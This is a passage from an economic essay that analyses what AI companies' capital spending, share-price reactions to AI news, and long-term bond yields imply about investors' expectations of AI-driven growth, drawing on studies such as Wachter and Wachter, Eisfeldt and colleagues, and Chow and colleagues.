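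In the model, output in the AI sector depends on the sector's capital and productivity. Companies add capital until one more dollar of it earns just enough to cover wear and the return investors require. The amount of capital they want is therefore proportional to productivity, so if productivity doubles, they want twice as much. The required return, which nobody can observe, cancels out of the comparison.

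The calculation uses spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. They spent $155 billion in 2022, before the boom. Wachter and Wachter assume that equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, so $155 billion was just enough to maintain a stock of $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 they put total spending at $2,452 billion. If productivity jumps by a factor b, the companies have to replace worn equipment in the first year, expand the stock to b times its old size, and then maintain the larger stock for three years:

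2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (b − 1) + 0.75 × b)

This gives b ≈ 2.7, meaning the companies are behaving as if AI had made the sector 2.7 times as productive. That alone would add about 5% to American output by 2030, far more than estimates such as Acemoglu's, which start from the tasks AI can do.

The model includes a 50% chance of a further jump of the same size in 2029 and a 50% chance of another in 2030.

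| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Added output by 2030 | Added growth per year | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 0.8% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 2.8% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 8.3% | 39% |

The scenarios are less extreme than their names suggest. Even the "singularity" scenario adds 8.3% a year, far below the 30% in Chow and colleagues' strict definition of transformative AI.

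The estimate of 2.7 comes from data, but the table depends mostly on an assumed probability of 50%. Wachter and Wachter chose that figure because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about a yes-or-no event, and they point out that forecasts by AI companies and researchers differ enormously. For the years after 2030, they infer the probability from share prices. The S&P 500 pays dividends of about 1.06% of its price, and they take the required return to be about 8%, so dividends would have to grow by about 7% a year. For AI jumps to supply that growth, the probability of one would have to be about 4% a year. This calculation is shaky because the dividend figure leaves out buybacks, through which American companies return a lot of cash. Counting buybacks would lower the growth needed.

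The estimate of 2.7 has its own weaknesses. Three-quarters of the $2,452 billion was still a forecast when the paper appeared, and the 2027 figure of $1,090 billion was the economists' own estimate because no company had given a figure for that year. If equipment lasts six years instead of four, b falls to about 2.3. The model also treats every dollar spent as a dollar's worth of equipment, so if memory or chips become more expensive, the extra spending is counted as a sign that companies expect higher productivity.

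A more basic problem is that the method measures what managers believe. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be too optimistic, as telephone companies were when they laid too much fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s. Each company may also be investing as if it will win most of the market, which they can't all do. When the economists ran the calculation for each company separately, the implied jump ranged from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. They add that caution or a wish to protect monopoly profits could instead make companies invest too little.

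Todd's calculation from share prices and this one from spending both give a large but bounded effect. They suggest that the people spending the money expect AI to matter a great deal by 2030. But the spending through 2027 gives no direct information about what they expect after that, because the model ties it entirely to a jump that has already happened.

### Whether the prices are a bubble

In *Russell's Teapot*, the economist Servaas Storm (2026) argued in April that the AI boom had peaked and was "about to pop". He warned that AI companies were running short of cash, a price war was starting, private lenders had lent too much to software companies and data centers, and inflation and interest rates were rising. Even without these problems, he expected the productivity gains to be too small to justify the spending on AI. He cited a survey in which about 80% of 6,000 firms saw no measurable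 effect on employment or productivity over three years, and a report that 95% of companies' trials of generative AI had earned nothing.

Storm also pointed to falling share prices. Microsoft had lost a quarter of its value in the first three months of 2026, Oracle had lost 47% from its peak, and Nvidia's price-to-earnings ratio had returned to its level before ChatGPT's release.

The main reply to the argument that AI companies are overpriced is that their revenue has kept growing. Nvidia's quarterly sales doubled in the year to October 2026. In late 2025, Damodaran called the market for language models a "big market delusion", in which each company's price was plausible but the prices together required more revenue than the market could supply. OpenAI was then valued at $500 billion on annual revenue of $13 billion, and Anthropic at $350 billion on $7 billion. By July 2026 their combined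 revenue had risen from $20 billion to an annual rate of $100 billion, which removed much of the gap he described but doesn't prove the prices right.

Storm's claim that language models cannot reason now looks wrong, since one of them helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis seven months after he wrote it. His survey evidence is stronger, but it covers the years before AI agents were in wide use, and customers have since multiplied their spending.

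Nvidia's falling price-to-earnings ratio also weakens the case for a bubble. In May 2023 the economist Jeremy Siegel told Fortune (2023) that the AI boom was "not a bubble yet", because Nvidia had real earnings, while dot-com companies had reached tremendous valuations without any. Nvidia now trades at 15 times its current profit, a lower ratio than in May 2023. Investors have also stopped treating AI companies as a group. Goldman Sachs found that the average correlation between the hyperscalers' share prices fell from 80% to 20% in the second half of 2025, as investors favored those that could show revenue from their spending.

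A low price-to-earnings ratio can mislead, though, because companies in cyclical industries often look cheapest at the top of a boom, when investors expect profits to fall. If there is a bubble in Nvidia, it is now more likely to be in its profits than in the price investors pay for them. Doubling sales can't settle that question, because Nvidia's sales are other companies' investment. Its data-center revenue from customers other than the hyperscalers grew 195% in a year to $47.5 billion a quarter. Those customers include the specialist cloud companies and AI startups that rely most on investors' money and on Nvidia's support.

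Revenue from AI users would be better evidence. By the payback condition, the $800 billion that hyperscalers are spending in 2026 has to bring in about $320 billion a year for four years to earn a 15% return, before power and staff costs. Not all of that spending is for AI, but the 2027 spending will require at least as much additional revenue, so AI revenue has to keep growing very fast for several more years.

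## How share prices reacted to AI news

An analyst who turns a share price into a revenue forecast has to guess at margins, required returns and what the company will look like years from now. Most of these guesses stay the same from one day to the next, so a price's change after news is often easier to interpret than its level.

Economists measure such changes with event studies. The researcher picks the date of the news and a window of days around it, then estimates what the share would have returned without the news, usually from how closely it followed the market in earlier months. The rest is the abnormal return:

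abnormal return = actual return − β × market return

Here β (beta) is the share's usual percentage move when the market moves by 1%. If a share with a beta of 1.5 rises 7% on a day when the market rises 2%, its abnormal return is 4%.

A large abnormal return means the news surprised investors, so the earlier price hadn't fully allowed for it. A small one may mean that investors expected the news, overlooked it, or decided that it wouldn't affect profits.

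Share prices also react less to equally important news when investors already think an AI boom is likely. In the earlier example, a share is worth 40 in a boom and 1 otherwise. News that raises the chance of a boom from 2.6% to 5% lifts the price from 2 to 2.95, a gain of 47%. If the chance rises by the same amount from 50%, the gain is less than 5%.

A single company's share price moves for many reasons, so researchers can rarely detect a 2% effect in it. Instead, they usually compare two large groups of companies that differ in how much the news should affect them.

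### ChatGPT's release

In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) measured how exposed companies were to the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They took a US database that breaks 923 occupations into 19,265 tasks and had a language model judge whether a tool like ChatGPT could at least halve the time each task took. They averaged the answers by occupation, then by company, using millions of online employee profiles to identify the occupations at each firm. About 40% of white-collar tasks counted as exposed, against 9% of blue-collar and service tasks. Among the largest American companies, IBM was the most exposed, while Starbucks, Walmart and UPS were near the bottom.

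They then sorted shares into five groups by exposure and followed them until 14 December. After adjusting for the market, the most exposed group beat the least exposed by 0.44% a day, or almost 5% over the eleven trading days. The gap was 0.35% a day after they also adjusted for size, value and other standard explanations of returns, and 0.38% when they left out technology companies as well. The gap also appeared within industries. They found no significant gap just before or after this period, and the gain didn't reverse.

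The study's weakness is that it rests on one event. Investors had other news in those two weeks, including a speech by the Federal Reserve's chairman on 30 November that sent American shares up 3% in a day, and an inflation report on 13 December. If companies with many office workers are more sensitive to interest rates, this news, rather than ChatGPT, may explain some of the gap, and checking quieter weeks can't rule that out. But exposed companies later had larger increases in analysts' earnings forecasts and in reported profitability, which suggests that investors had noticed a real advantage.

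Share prices were slow to adjust fully. In the first version of their study, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) found that the gap had widened to over 9% by 31 March 2023. Some of the later gain came in early March, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4. The researchers couldn't run the same test on GPT-4 because its release was widely expected, which spread its effect on prices over the preceding months. The same problem applies to most major models released since then.

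Investors worked out within two weeks of ChatGPT's release which companies employed people whose work a chatbot could do, but they took almost six months to work out who would sell the chips. Nvidia's shares were lower at the end of December 2022 than on the day before the release, and their big jump came only in May 2023, when the company raised its sales forecast.

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, examined 29 releases of leading AI models. They measured a company's exposure by how closely its share price had moved with growth in AI use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to more than 400 models. Over the five days around a release, the most exposed shares beat the least exposed by 1.7%. Adjusting for standard risk factors reduced the gap to 0.9%, which is only weakly significant.

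In the same study, exposed shares also outperformed in weeks without a major AI release. Their average lead was 0.60% a week over the whole sample and 0.34% a week with the release weeks excluded. Investors were therefore learning about AI from more than model launches, perhaps from adoption figures, company results and leaks, so adding up the reactions to launches underestimates how much AI has moved share prices.

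### DeepSeek, January 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory attached to a hedge fund, released a reasoning model called R1 on Monday 20 January 2025. It published the model's weights, so anyone with the hardware could run it. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science tests. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

The training cost drew even more attention. In late December, DeepSeek had reported that training the underlying base model cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites Stanford estimates of about $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for a large Llama model from Meta. Analysts later doubted DeepSeek's account of its costs.

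American markets were closed for a holiday on 20 January. Nvidia's shares rose over the next four trading days, helped by the announcement of Stargate, a $500 billion data-center project. On Monday 27 January the shares fell from $142.62 to $118.51, erasing $593.7 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any company in Wall Street history, according to California Insider's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History*.

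An event study would subtract the market's fall of 1.5%, multiplied by Nvidia's beta, from Nvidia's fall. With a beta of 2, that leaves an abnormal return of about −14%. But Nvidia was then nearly 7% of the S&P 500, so its fall alone took about one percentage point off the index. Subtracting the market's return therefore removes some of the effect the researcher wants to measure. This problem has grown as AI companies have become a larger share of the index.

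DeepSeek had published the technical information a week before prices fell, and the cost figure a month before. If investors had understood and believed it at once, Nvidia's share price should have fallen on 21 January. Taboga attributes the delayed fall to usage data and outside analyses that circulated in the meantime. That is a reasonable defense of investors, because on 20 January nobody outside DeepSeek could be sure the model was as good as the company claimed.

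Investors may instead have reacted to publicity. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) puts the peak of public attention on 27 January, although machine-learning specialists had noticed R1 immediately. By then, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American chart, but an app's popularity has little to do with how many chips the world needs. The specialists may also have understood R1 and seen no threat to Nvidia, in which case Nvidia's share price reflected better information before the fall than after it.

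Later events favor the specialists' view. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Taboga reports that weekly use on OpenRouter rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Some of that growth reflects OpenRouter's growing popularity. But use of closed models from the four leading American laboratories rose almost fortyfold on the site, even as their share of its traffic fell from 64% to 23%. Cheaper AI led people to use far more of it, a pattern economists call the Jevons paradox.

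Leswing's *Nvidia shares hit record* reports that Nvidia closed at a new record of $154.31 in June 2025, five months after the fall. Under the backward valuation used earlier, with a 10% return, a 50% margin and a final price-earnings ratio of 23, the fall cut the revenue Nvidia needed by January 2030 to justify its share price from about $490 billion to about $407 billion. Nvidia is now heading for more than $400 billion three years early, so the fall looks like a mistake. Investors may still have been right in January 2025 that cheap training was a risk to chip sales, even though that risk did not materialize.

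During the DeepSeek selloff in the week of 27 January 2025, two AI funds with large holdings in hardware companies lost about 5%, while one that favored software gained 3.3% (Lamont, 2025, *Lessons For European ETF Investors From the DeepSeek AI Stock Selloff*).

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, another open model close to the best American ones. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens and did not claim that training the model had cost unusually little. The broad indexes fell by almost the same amount as in the DeepSeek episode, but different companies lost value.

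| Change in price | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Main chip index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI laboratory) | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI laboratory) | Not listed | −35.1% |

Taboga thinks investors took R1 as news about how many chips AI needs and K3 as news about how many companies can supply a good model. Zhipu had made the best open model before K3, and it has no large cloud or consumer business to fall back on. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which have such businesses, barely moved. This pattern fits the explanation well, but the K3 window also included company results, a wider sell-off in chip shares and a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. Taboga doesn't try to separate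 their effects from the model's.

### Software shares in 2026

On Friday 30 January 2026 Anthropic released 11 plug-ins for Claude Cowork, an AI agent that does office work. One of them reviews contracts and sorts confidentiality agreements. The following Tuesday, shares in companies that sell legal information and services fell sharply. Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse* reports falls of about 15% for Thomson Reuters, 14% for RELX, 13% for Wolters Kluwer and nearly 20% for LegalZoom. Bloomberg's *Anthropic AI Tool Sparks Selloff From Software to Broader Market* (2026) put the day's losses across software, financial services and asset management at $285 billion. A Goldman Sachs basket of American software shares fell 6%, while the Nasdaq 100 fell 1.6%.

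The plug-ins can't explain the whole decline, because it had begun before Anthropic released them. The Edge Singapore reported that a large software fund fell 4.6% that Tuesday, its sixth daily loss in a row, and had dropped 15% in January, its worst month since 2008. An event study that ignored the earlier losses would attribute too much of the decline to the plug-ins. But a 15% monthly fall averages less than 1% per trading day, so most of Tuesday's loss looks like a reaction to something new.

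Shares of publishing and information companies, a category that includes software publishers, rose in December 2022 on the news of ChatGPT. Investors seemed to expect AI to cut these companies' costs, and Eisfeldt and colleagues found that companies with a lot of data gained most. By February 2026 investors feared that AI would replace the products themselves, even at Thomson Reuters, whose legal database was supposed to protect it. An abnormal return reflects what investors believed that week, and they can later change their minds about whether AI will help or hurt a company.

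A small drop in expected long-run growth can lower a share price by 15%. In the earlier example of a share worth 20, cutting expected growth from 3% to 2.1% brings the price down to 17. This can happen while the company's sales are still growing, and several years of results may pass before anyone knows whether the change was justified.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set off a milder fall in software shares in September. The model can fill in online forms, update customer records and install software by itself, which threatens companies that charge for each employee who uses their programs. On 8 September, Salesforce and Intuit fell about 4%, ServiceNow fell about 5%, and an index of software shares lost 1.4%, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai's *软件股的AI焦虑又来了，Astra成了新变量* (2026). Less than two weeks earlier, Salesforce had risen as much as 14% in after-hours trading and Snowflake more than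 20%, after both reported growing revenue from AI. Salesforce's AI agent and data products were bringing in almost $3.9 billion a year, more than triple the figure a year earlier.

Astra was a much more capable agent than anything available in February, but share prices reacted less to it. Investors may have already allowed for better agents, or the new AI revenue may have reassured them. The figures are consistent with either explanation.

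### The fall of November 2026

Chip shares fell far more in November 2026 than after DeepSeek, and this time no AI model caused the fall. The Nasdaq Composite had reached a record on 6 October. Shares in neoclouds, the smaller companies that rent out AI computing, then began to slide because these companies depend on borrowed money and interest rates had risen in late summer.

Technology shares dropped on 4 November 2026, the day after Democrats won both houses of Congress, and on 5 November the Philadelphia semiconductor index fell as much as 11.2%. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that Nvidia fell 9% during the day, AMD 15% and the cloud provider CoreWeave 12%, and that the Nasdaq 100 was heading for a loss of more than $2 trillion. Investors feared that the new Congress would slow the building of data centers, which many communities dislike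 because they use so much power and water. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30% of the American capacity due in 2028 at risk.

Investors seem to have been worried about financing as well as politics. A pause in building would make existing data centers scarcer and more valuable, which should have helped CoreWeave somewhat, but its shares slumped and the cost of insuring its debt against default reached a record high. Shares in Amazon and Alphabet, which can pay for data centers out of their profits, fell only about 2%.

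On 8 November Nvidia's board announced an independent investigation, after reports that a foreign intelligence operation had targeted Jensen Huang, the founder and chief executive. The board said it had no reason to believe any secrets had leaked. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Colette Kress, the finance chief, took over temporarily. By 20 November Nvidia's shares had fallen more than 29% since the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026), even though the company had just reported a doubling of quarterly revenue.

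The board had brought Huang back by 23 November, and AI shares briefly rallied. Bomey (2026), in *Stocks sink as Jensen Huang sugar high fades*, reports that Nvidia fell another 3.9% on 25 November. S&P Global had warned that it might cut Nvidia's credit rating, citing concerns about the board's independence and the company's reliance on one man. Inflation of 3.8% had also made a rise in interest rates more likely. By then Nvidia had lost nearly $1 trillion in market value since the scandal broke and more than $2 trillion since its October peak, so more than half of the loss came before the news about Huang.

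It is hard to isolate the scandal's effect on Nvidia's share price by comparing Nvidia with similar companies, because the scandal may have moved their shares too. Broadcom, which also makes AI chips, was up 6% for the month on 20 November, about 35 percentage points better than Nvidia. But Broadcom designs chips for customers who want an alternative to Nvidia, so it may have gained from the scandal, in which case the gap overstates Nvidia's loss. Nebius and IREN, two neoclouds, fell more than 35%. Investors were asking whether Nvidia would go on financing its customers without Huang, so the scandal may explain part of that fall.

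AI advanced quickly throughout the autumn. Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, the same day the chip index lost nearly 11%. The proof may have had no effect on chip shares, or raised them slightly while other news pushed them down. An event study could not detect a 2% reaction to a model or a proof in a month when the index moved by 11% on two days. Share prices that autumn reflected elections, interest rates, debt and the management of one company at least as much as what AI could do.

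### AI shares as insurance

Even without such distractions, a rise in AI share prices may overstate how likely investors think an AI leap is, because they may buy the shares partly to protect themselves against losing out to AI, as people do in Chen's model.

In the model, a leap raises listed AI companies' dividends to 3.2 times their previous level and other companies' dividends to 1.2 times. It also leaves the typical investor a quarter poorer, which makes each dollar worth about 3.2 times as much to them. A buyer therefore values the AI dividend after a leap at about ten times today's dividend (3.2 × 3.2), and the other dividend at about four times (1.2 × 3.2).

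Chen calculates that with no chance of a leap, AI shares and other shares would both sell for about 9.5 times their dividends. With a 1% chance each year, AI shares would sell for 26.5 times their dividends and other shares for 13.3 times, a gap of about 100%. Most of that gap arises because AI shares act as insurance against the leap. If a dollar were worth no more to investors after the leap than at any other time, the multiples would be 11.8 and 9.7, a gap of about 22%.

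Someone who reads share prices as forecasts without accounting for the insurance motive would overestimate the chance of a leap in AI. If AI shares traded at twice the usual multiple, this observer would infer a chance of about 4% a year, or about 34% over ten years, whereas the investors in the model believe it is about 10% over ten years. Extinction risk, by contrast, lowers the multiple, since no share pays out if everyone is dead. If one leap in five ends in extinction, AI shares trade at 1.7 times the usual multiple instead of 2.0.

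The evidence that real AI shares carry a large insurance premium is weak. Chen points out that the Nasdaq has gained about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but faster earnings growth could also explain this. Nvidia traded at 15 times profit in November 2026, which leaves little room for a large premium unless investors expect its profits to fall sharply.

Returns also don't clearly support the idea that investors buy shares as insurance against AI advances. If they did, they would accept a lower average return in exchange for protection, so the shares that do best when AI advances should earn less over time. Borri and colleagues found that these shares earned more. But their sample covers only January 2024 to April 2026, when AI repeatedly did better than expected, and shares bought as insurance would also have earned high returns in such a period.

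Events in November 2026 showed that AI shares can fail to protect people whose jobs are at risk from AI. The shares pay off when AI progress turns into profits for listed companies. If voters respond to the threat to jobs by restricting data centers, the shares may fall while these workers' job prospects are also getting worse.

In the model, AI shares carry an insurance premium because the public can't buy the private companies that would gain most from a leap in AI, and the premium would largely disappear if they could. Investors will be able to test this if OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares, because the premium on other AI shares should then shrink even if nobody's view of AI has changed.

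## What the level of long-term interest rates says about AI timelines

An AI company's share price depends on what that company will earn, which many things besides AI can change, as happened in the autumn of 2026. A government bond pays the same whichever companies succeed, so its yield depends on what people expect for the economy as a whole. In January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, Chow and colleagues used bond yields to argue that investors did not expect transformative AI for decades. The real interest rate on thirty-year US government bonds was then about 1.6%. They calculated that the rate would be about three percentage points higher if investors believed one well-known forecast of when transformative AI would arrive.

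Chow and colleagues thought that either transformative AI was unlikely within the next thirty to fifty years, or bond investors were making a mistake from which somebody could earn about a trillion dollars. They leaned toward the first explanation. They turned the post into a paper in November 2023 and were still revising it in June 2026.

### The Ramsey rule

People who expect to be much richer in ten years, or dead, have less reason to save. If many people come to believe either thing, they save less and try to borrow more, and interest rates rise until enough of them are willing to lend again. The Ramsey rule puts this into a formula:

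real interest rate = impatience + (aversion × growth) + yearly risk of extinction

Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, other things being equal. Growth is how fast consumption per person rises each year. Aversion, short for aversion to uneven consumption, measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less useful as people get richer. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them at an aversion of 1, and cuts it to a quarter at an aversion of 2. Chow and colleagues count the extinction risk as part of impatience, which gives the same answer.

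With impatience of 1%, aversion of 1, growth of 2% and no extinction risk, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone were certain that growth would be 30%, the rate would be 31%. With growth still at 2%, an extinction risk of 2% a year would raise the rate from 3% to 5%. Real rates never went above 5% in the data that Chow and colleagues collected, which go back to 1985 for Britain.

Economists commonly use values from 0.5 to 5 for risk aversion, but even at 0.5, growth of 30% a year would imply a real interest rate of 16%.

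### A ten-year bond and a chance of a boom

Because transformative AI is uncertain, we need to estimate how much a chance of it would raise yields. Suppose a bond pays an inflation-adjusted 100 in ten years, people discount the future at 1% a year out of impatience, and their risk aversion is 1. Without transformative AI, consumption grows 2% a year, so the bond is worth 74.1 today and yields 3% a year, compounded continuously.

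In the other world, growth jumps to 30% after five years and stays there for the remaining five. Consumption ends up at about five times its starting level, and a dollar is worth a quarter of what it would be in the ordinary world. A buyer who was certain of this boom would pay 18.3 for the bond, a yield of 17%.

A buyer who thinks the boom has a chance p will pay the average of the two prices:

price = 74.1 × (1 − p) + 18.3 × p

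In the last column of the table, human extinction at some point in the ten years replaces the boom, and the bond becomes worthless.

| Chance of the event | Price today | Yield, if the event is a boom | Yield, if the event is extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.1 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 73.5 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 5% | 71.3 | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 68.5 | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| 20% | 62.9 | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 46.2 | 7.7% | 9.9% |
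| 100% | 18.3 | 17.0% | No buyer |

The prices shown assume a boom. A small chance of a boom raises the yield only slightly. A 20% chance raises it from 3% to 4.6%, less than the 5.8% given by a weighted average of the ordinary 3% yield and the 17% boom yield. This is because buyers average prices rather than yields, and the ordinary world accounts for nearly all of the average price, since a future dollar is worth much more there.

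A 5% chance of any event, however extreme, can lower a bond's price by at most 5%. That raises the annual yield by at most about half a percentage point on a ten-year bond and by less than 0.2 points on a thirty-year bond. Changing the aversion makes little difference. The 5% chance of a boom adds 0.25 points to the ten-year yield at an aversion of 0.5 and 0.48 points at an aversion of 2.

Ordinary events easily hide effects of this size. According to Convex Trade's *10Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* (2026), the US ten-year real yield rose from 1.72% on 27 February 2026 to 2.13% within a month. That rise of 0.41 percentage points is as large as the one the example gives for a 5% chance of the greatest boom in history.

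### What published timelines would imply

Chow and colleagues did a similar calculation over thirty years. They smoothed a 2022 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, into a yearly chance of transformative AI of 2% until 2030, 3% until 2036 and 4% until 2052. In their model, growth is 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives. There is then a 15% chance that humanity goes extinct and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% a year.

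The model gives a thirty-year real rate of 5.9% under Cotra's timeline and 2.8% with no chance of transformative AI. Other timelines give other gaps:

| Belief held in January 2023 | Added to the thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% chance by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% chance by 2043 (Cotra) | About 3 points |
| 50% chance by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% chance by 2027 | 13 points |

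The interest rate implied by a given AI timeline depends little on whether AI is expected to cause extinction or growth. Under Cotra's timeline, raising the chance of extinction from 0% to 100% moves the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. This is the method's main attraction, because an observer doesn't need to know which outcome investors expect.

The model's main weakness is that it gives a real rate of 2.8% with no chance of transformative AI, when the actual rate was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that simple models overpredict real rates, and they rely on the differences between the rates for different timelines instead of the levels. But the error of 1.2 points is as large as the whole effect of a 20% chance by 2043. Bond prices in January 2023 were therefore strong evidence that investors did not see a 50% chance by 2027 or 2032, fairly good evidence that they did not share Cotra's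 timeline, and almost no evidence about whether they saw a 10% chance or none.

Growth is far below 30% with a year left before the end of 2027, so investors who ignored the shortest timeline have been right so far.

### Whether growth raises rates in practice

Economists have struggled to find the Ramsey rule in the data, but Chow and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence for it.

They first compared real yields on inflation-linked bonds, such as TIPS, with later economic growth. They recorded the yield at the end of each year in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, then average economic growth over the next ten, fifteen or twenty years. Higher yields came before faster growth. Taken literally, the American ten-year yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022 predicted growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade, and Britain's yield of −0.2% predicted 0.7%. They warn that this takes the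 relationship "far too seriously".

The chart's many dots represent few independent observations. The American data begin in 1999, so a ten-year comparison that ends in 2022 can use only the yields from 1999 to 2012. Those fourteen overlapping periods cover 23 years, or little more than two separate decades. Yields and growth change slowly, and growth in the four countries tends to move together, so a shared drift in yields and growth could produce the pattern by itself.

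The second kind of evidence comes from Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys professional forecasters in 89 countries about growth and inflation over the next ten years. Where a country had inflation-linked bonds, Chow and colleagues used their yields. For the larger group, they subtracted forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields. They also subtracted an estimate of the risk that the government would default. Then they estimated how the real rate moved with expected growth:

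change in real rate = α + β × change in expected growth

The estimates of β ranged from 0.2 to 1 and averaged 0.53, so when forecasters raised their growth forecast by one percentage point, the real rate tended to rise by about half a point. Nearly all the estimates were statistically significant at the 5% level. But changes in expected growth accounted for at most a tenth of the changes in real rates, and less than a twentieth in most of the regressions.

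The sample also contains nothing like transformative AI. To remove noisy observations, Chow and colleagues dropped every case in which expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between consecutive surveys, though they report that the results mostly hold with those cases included. A jump from 2% to 30% growth would be more than fifty times that limit. If β stayed at 0.53 over that range, real rates would rise by about 15 points and the argument would still work. Economists can judge whether β would stay there only from theory, because the world economy has never grown anywhere near that fast.

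Showing that growth expectations cause the change in rates is even harder. Chow and colleagues planned to use announcements of important new patents, which raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to interest rates, but this part of their November 2023 paper was unfinished. In a December 2024 abstract, reposted by Climateer Investing (2025), they state that higher growth expectations cause higher long-term real rates.

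Other economists have found a much weaker link between growth and real rates. Andrews and Farboodi list five studies, published between 2013 and 2024, in which the link was modest or even negative. Chow and colleagues blame the way those studies measured real rates. Most of them estimated expected inflation from past inflation, which can produce large errors. In September 2023 that method would have put expected American inflation at about 3.7%, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. A one-point error in the real rate is twice as large as the effect of a one-point change in expected growth.

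They also point out that the relationship between interest rates and growth reverses over short periods. When a central bank raises rates to fight inflation, growth slows for a year or two, so in studies of short-term rates, high rates will tend to go with low growth.

Both points are reasonable and explain why older studies might have missed a real effect, but they don't show that the effect is large. The most favorable estimates come from a few hundred observations in the countries that issue inflation-linked bonds. In the wider sample, Chow and colleagues found a coefficient of only 0.19 when they compared the level of rates with the level of expected growth. The data are consistent with a link that explains little of the year-to-year movement in real rates.

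Chow and colleagues found essentially no research on interest rates and extinction risk, so they relied on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about sixty years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both results fit the idea that people invest less in a future they may not see, though neither study measured interest rates.

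### How low yields could hide an expected boom

Even if the Ramsey rule is right for the economy as a whole, bond buyers might expect transformative AI and still accept a low yield. The most likely reason is that they don't expect to share in the gains. If AI makes only a few thousand people very rich, everyone else still has a reason to save.

In the 2023 post, Chow and colleagues replied that investors influence prices in proportion to their wealth. The few who expected to be rich would want to borrow against their future wealth, which would push up rates for everyone. Chow and colleagues added that growth of 30% a year would be impossible without benefits across the economy.

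The economist Caleb Maresca of New York University has since built a model in which the objection holds. AI automates most human labor and growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* explains the mechanism. People who live on wages and can't buy risky assets expect their wages to lose value, so they save as much as they can in safe bonds, the only asset open to them. The extra return on shares over bonds grows from 6% to more than 20% a year.

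This can last only if the owners of capital don't borrow at almost nothing to invest at more than 20%. They might hold back because the shares are extremely risky or because nobody will lend them enough. If either limit is weaker than Maresca assumes, their borrowing will raise the safe rate, as Chow and colleagues expected. The growth rate in his model, 11%, is also well below the 30% in Chow and colleagues' strict definition. But his model is a counterexample to the claim that every standard theory implies rising rates.

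Andrews and Farboodi report that the economist Ricardo Caballero reaches a similar result with a different argument. Rich households save a larger share of their income, so if AI profits go mostly to them, total saving rises and interest rates fall.

Maresca (2025) had earlier found the opposite in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. In the paper's model, AI takes over all human work on the day it arrives, and each household receives a share of that AI labor in proportion to the capital it owns. Everyone therefore has a reason to accumulate capital beforehand. Bonds don't count toward the share, so people will hold them only if they pay much more interest than usual.

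| Timeline | One-year rate without the race | One-year rate with it | Thirty-year rate without the race | Thirty-year rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 3.1% | 9.9% | 7.2% | 12.2% |
| Metaculus | 3.1% | 16.3% | 5.7% | 12.5% |

Metaculus is a website that combines the public's forecasts. Its users expected transformative AI sooner than Cotra did, which is why its one-year rate is higher.

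If people behaved this way, low yields would be even stronger evidence that they don't expect transformative AI soon. But the households in the model save about 80% of everything the economy produces, which Maresca himself calls extreme. The result also depends on bonds not counting toward a household's share of AI labor. If bonds counted just as factories do, people would want both equally, and all that saving would push both returns down. It's hard to see why a million dollars in Treasury bonds would buy less influence in politics or in a market for AI systems than a million dollars in shares.

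Maresca wrote in his second paper that the two results "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". That range runs from safe rates near zero to one-year rates of 16%, so it includes every US yield in this period.

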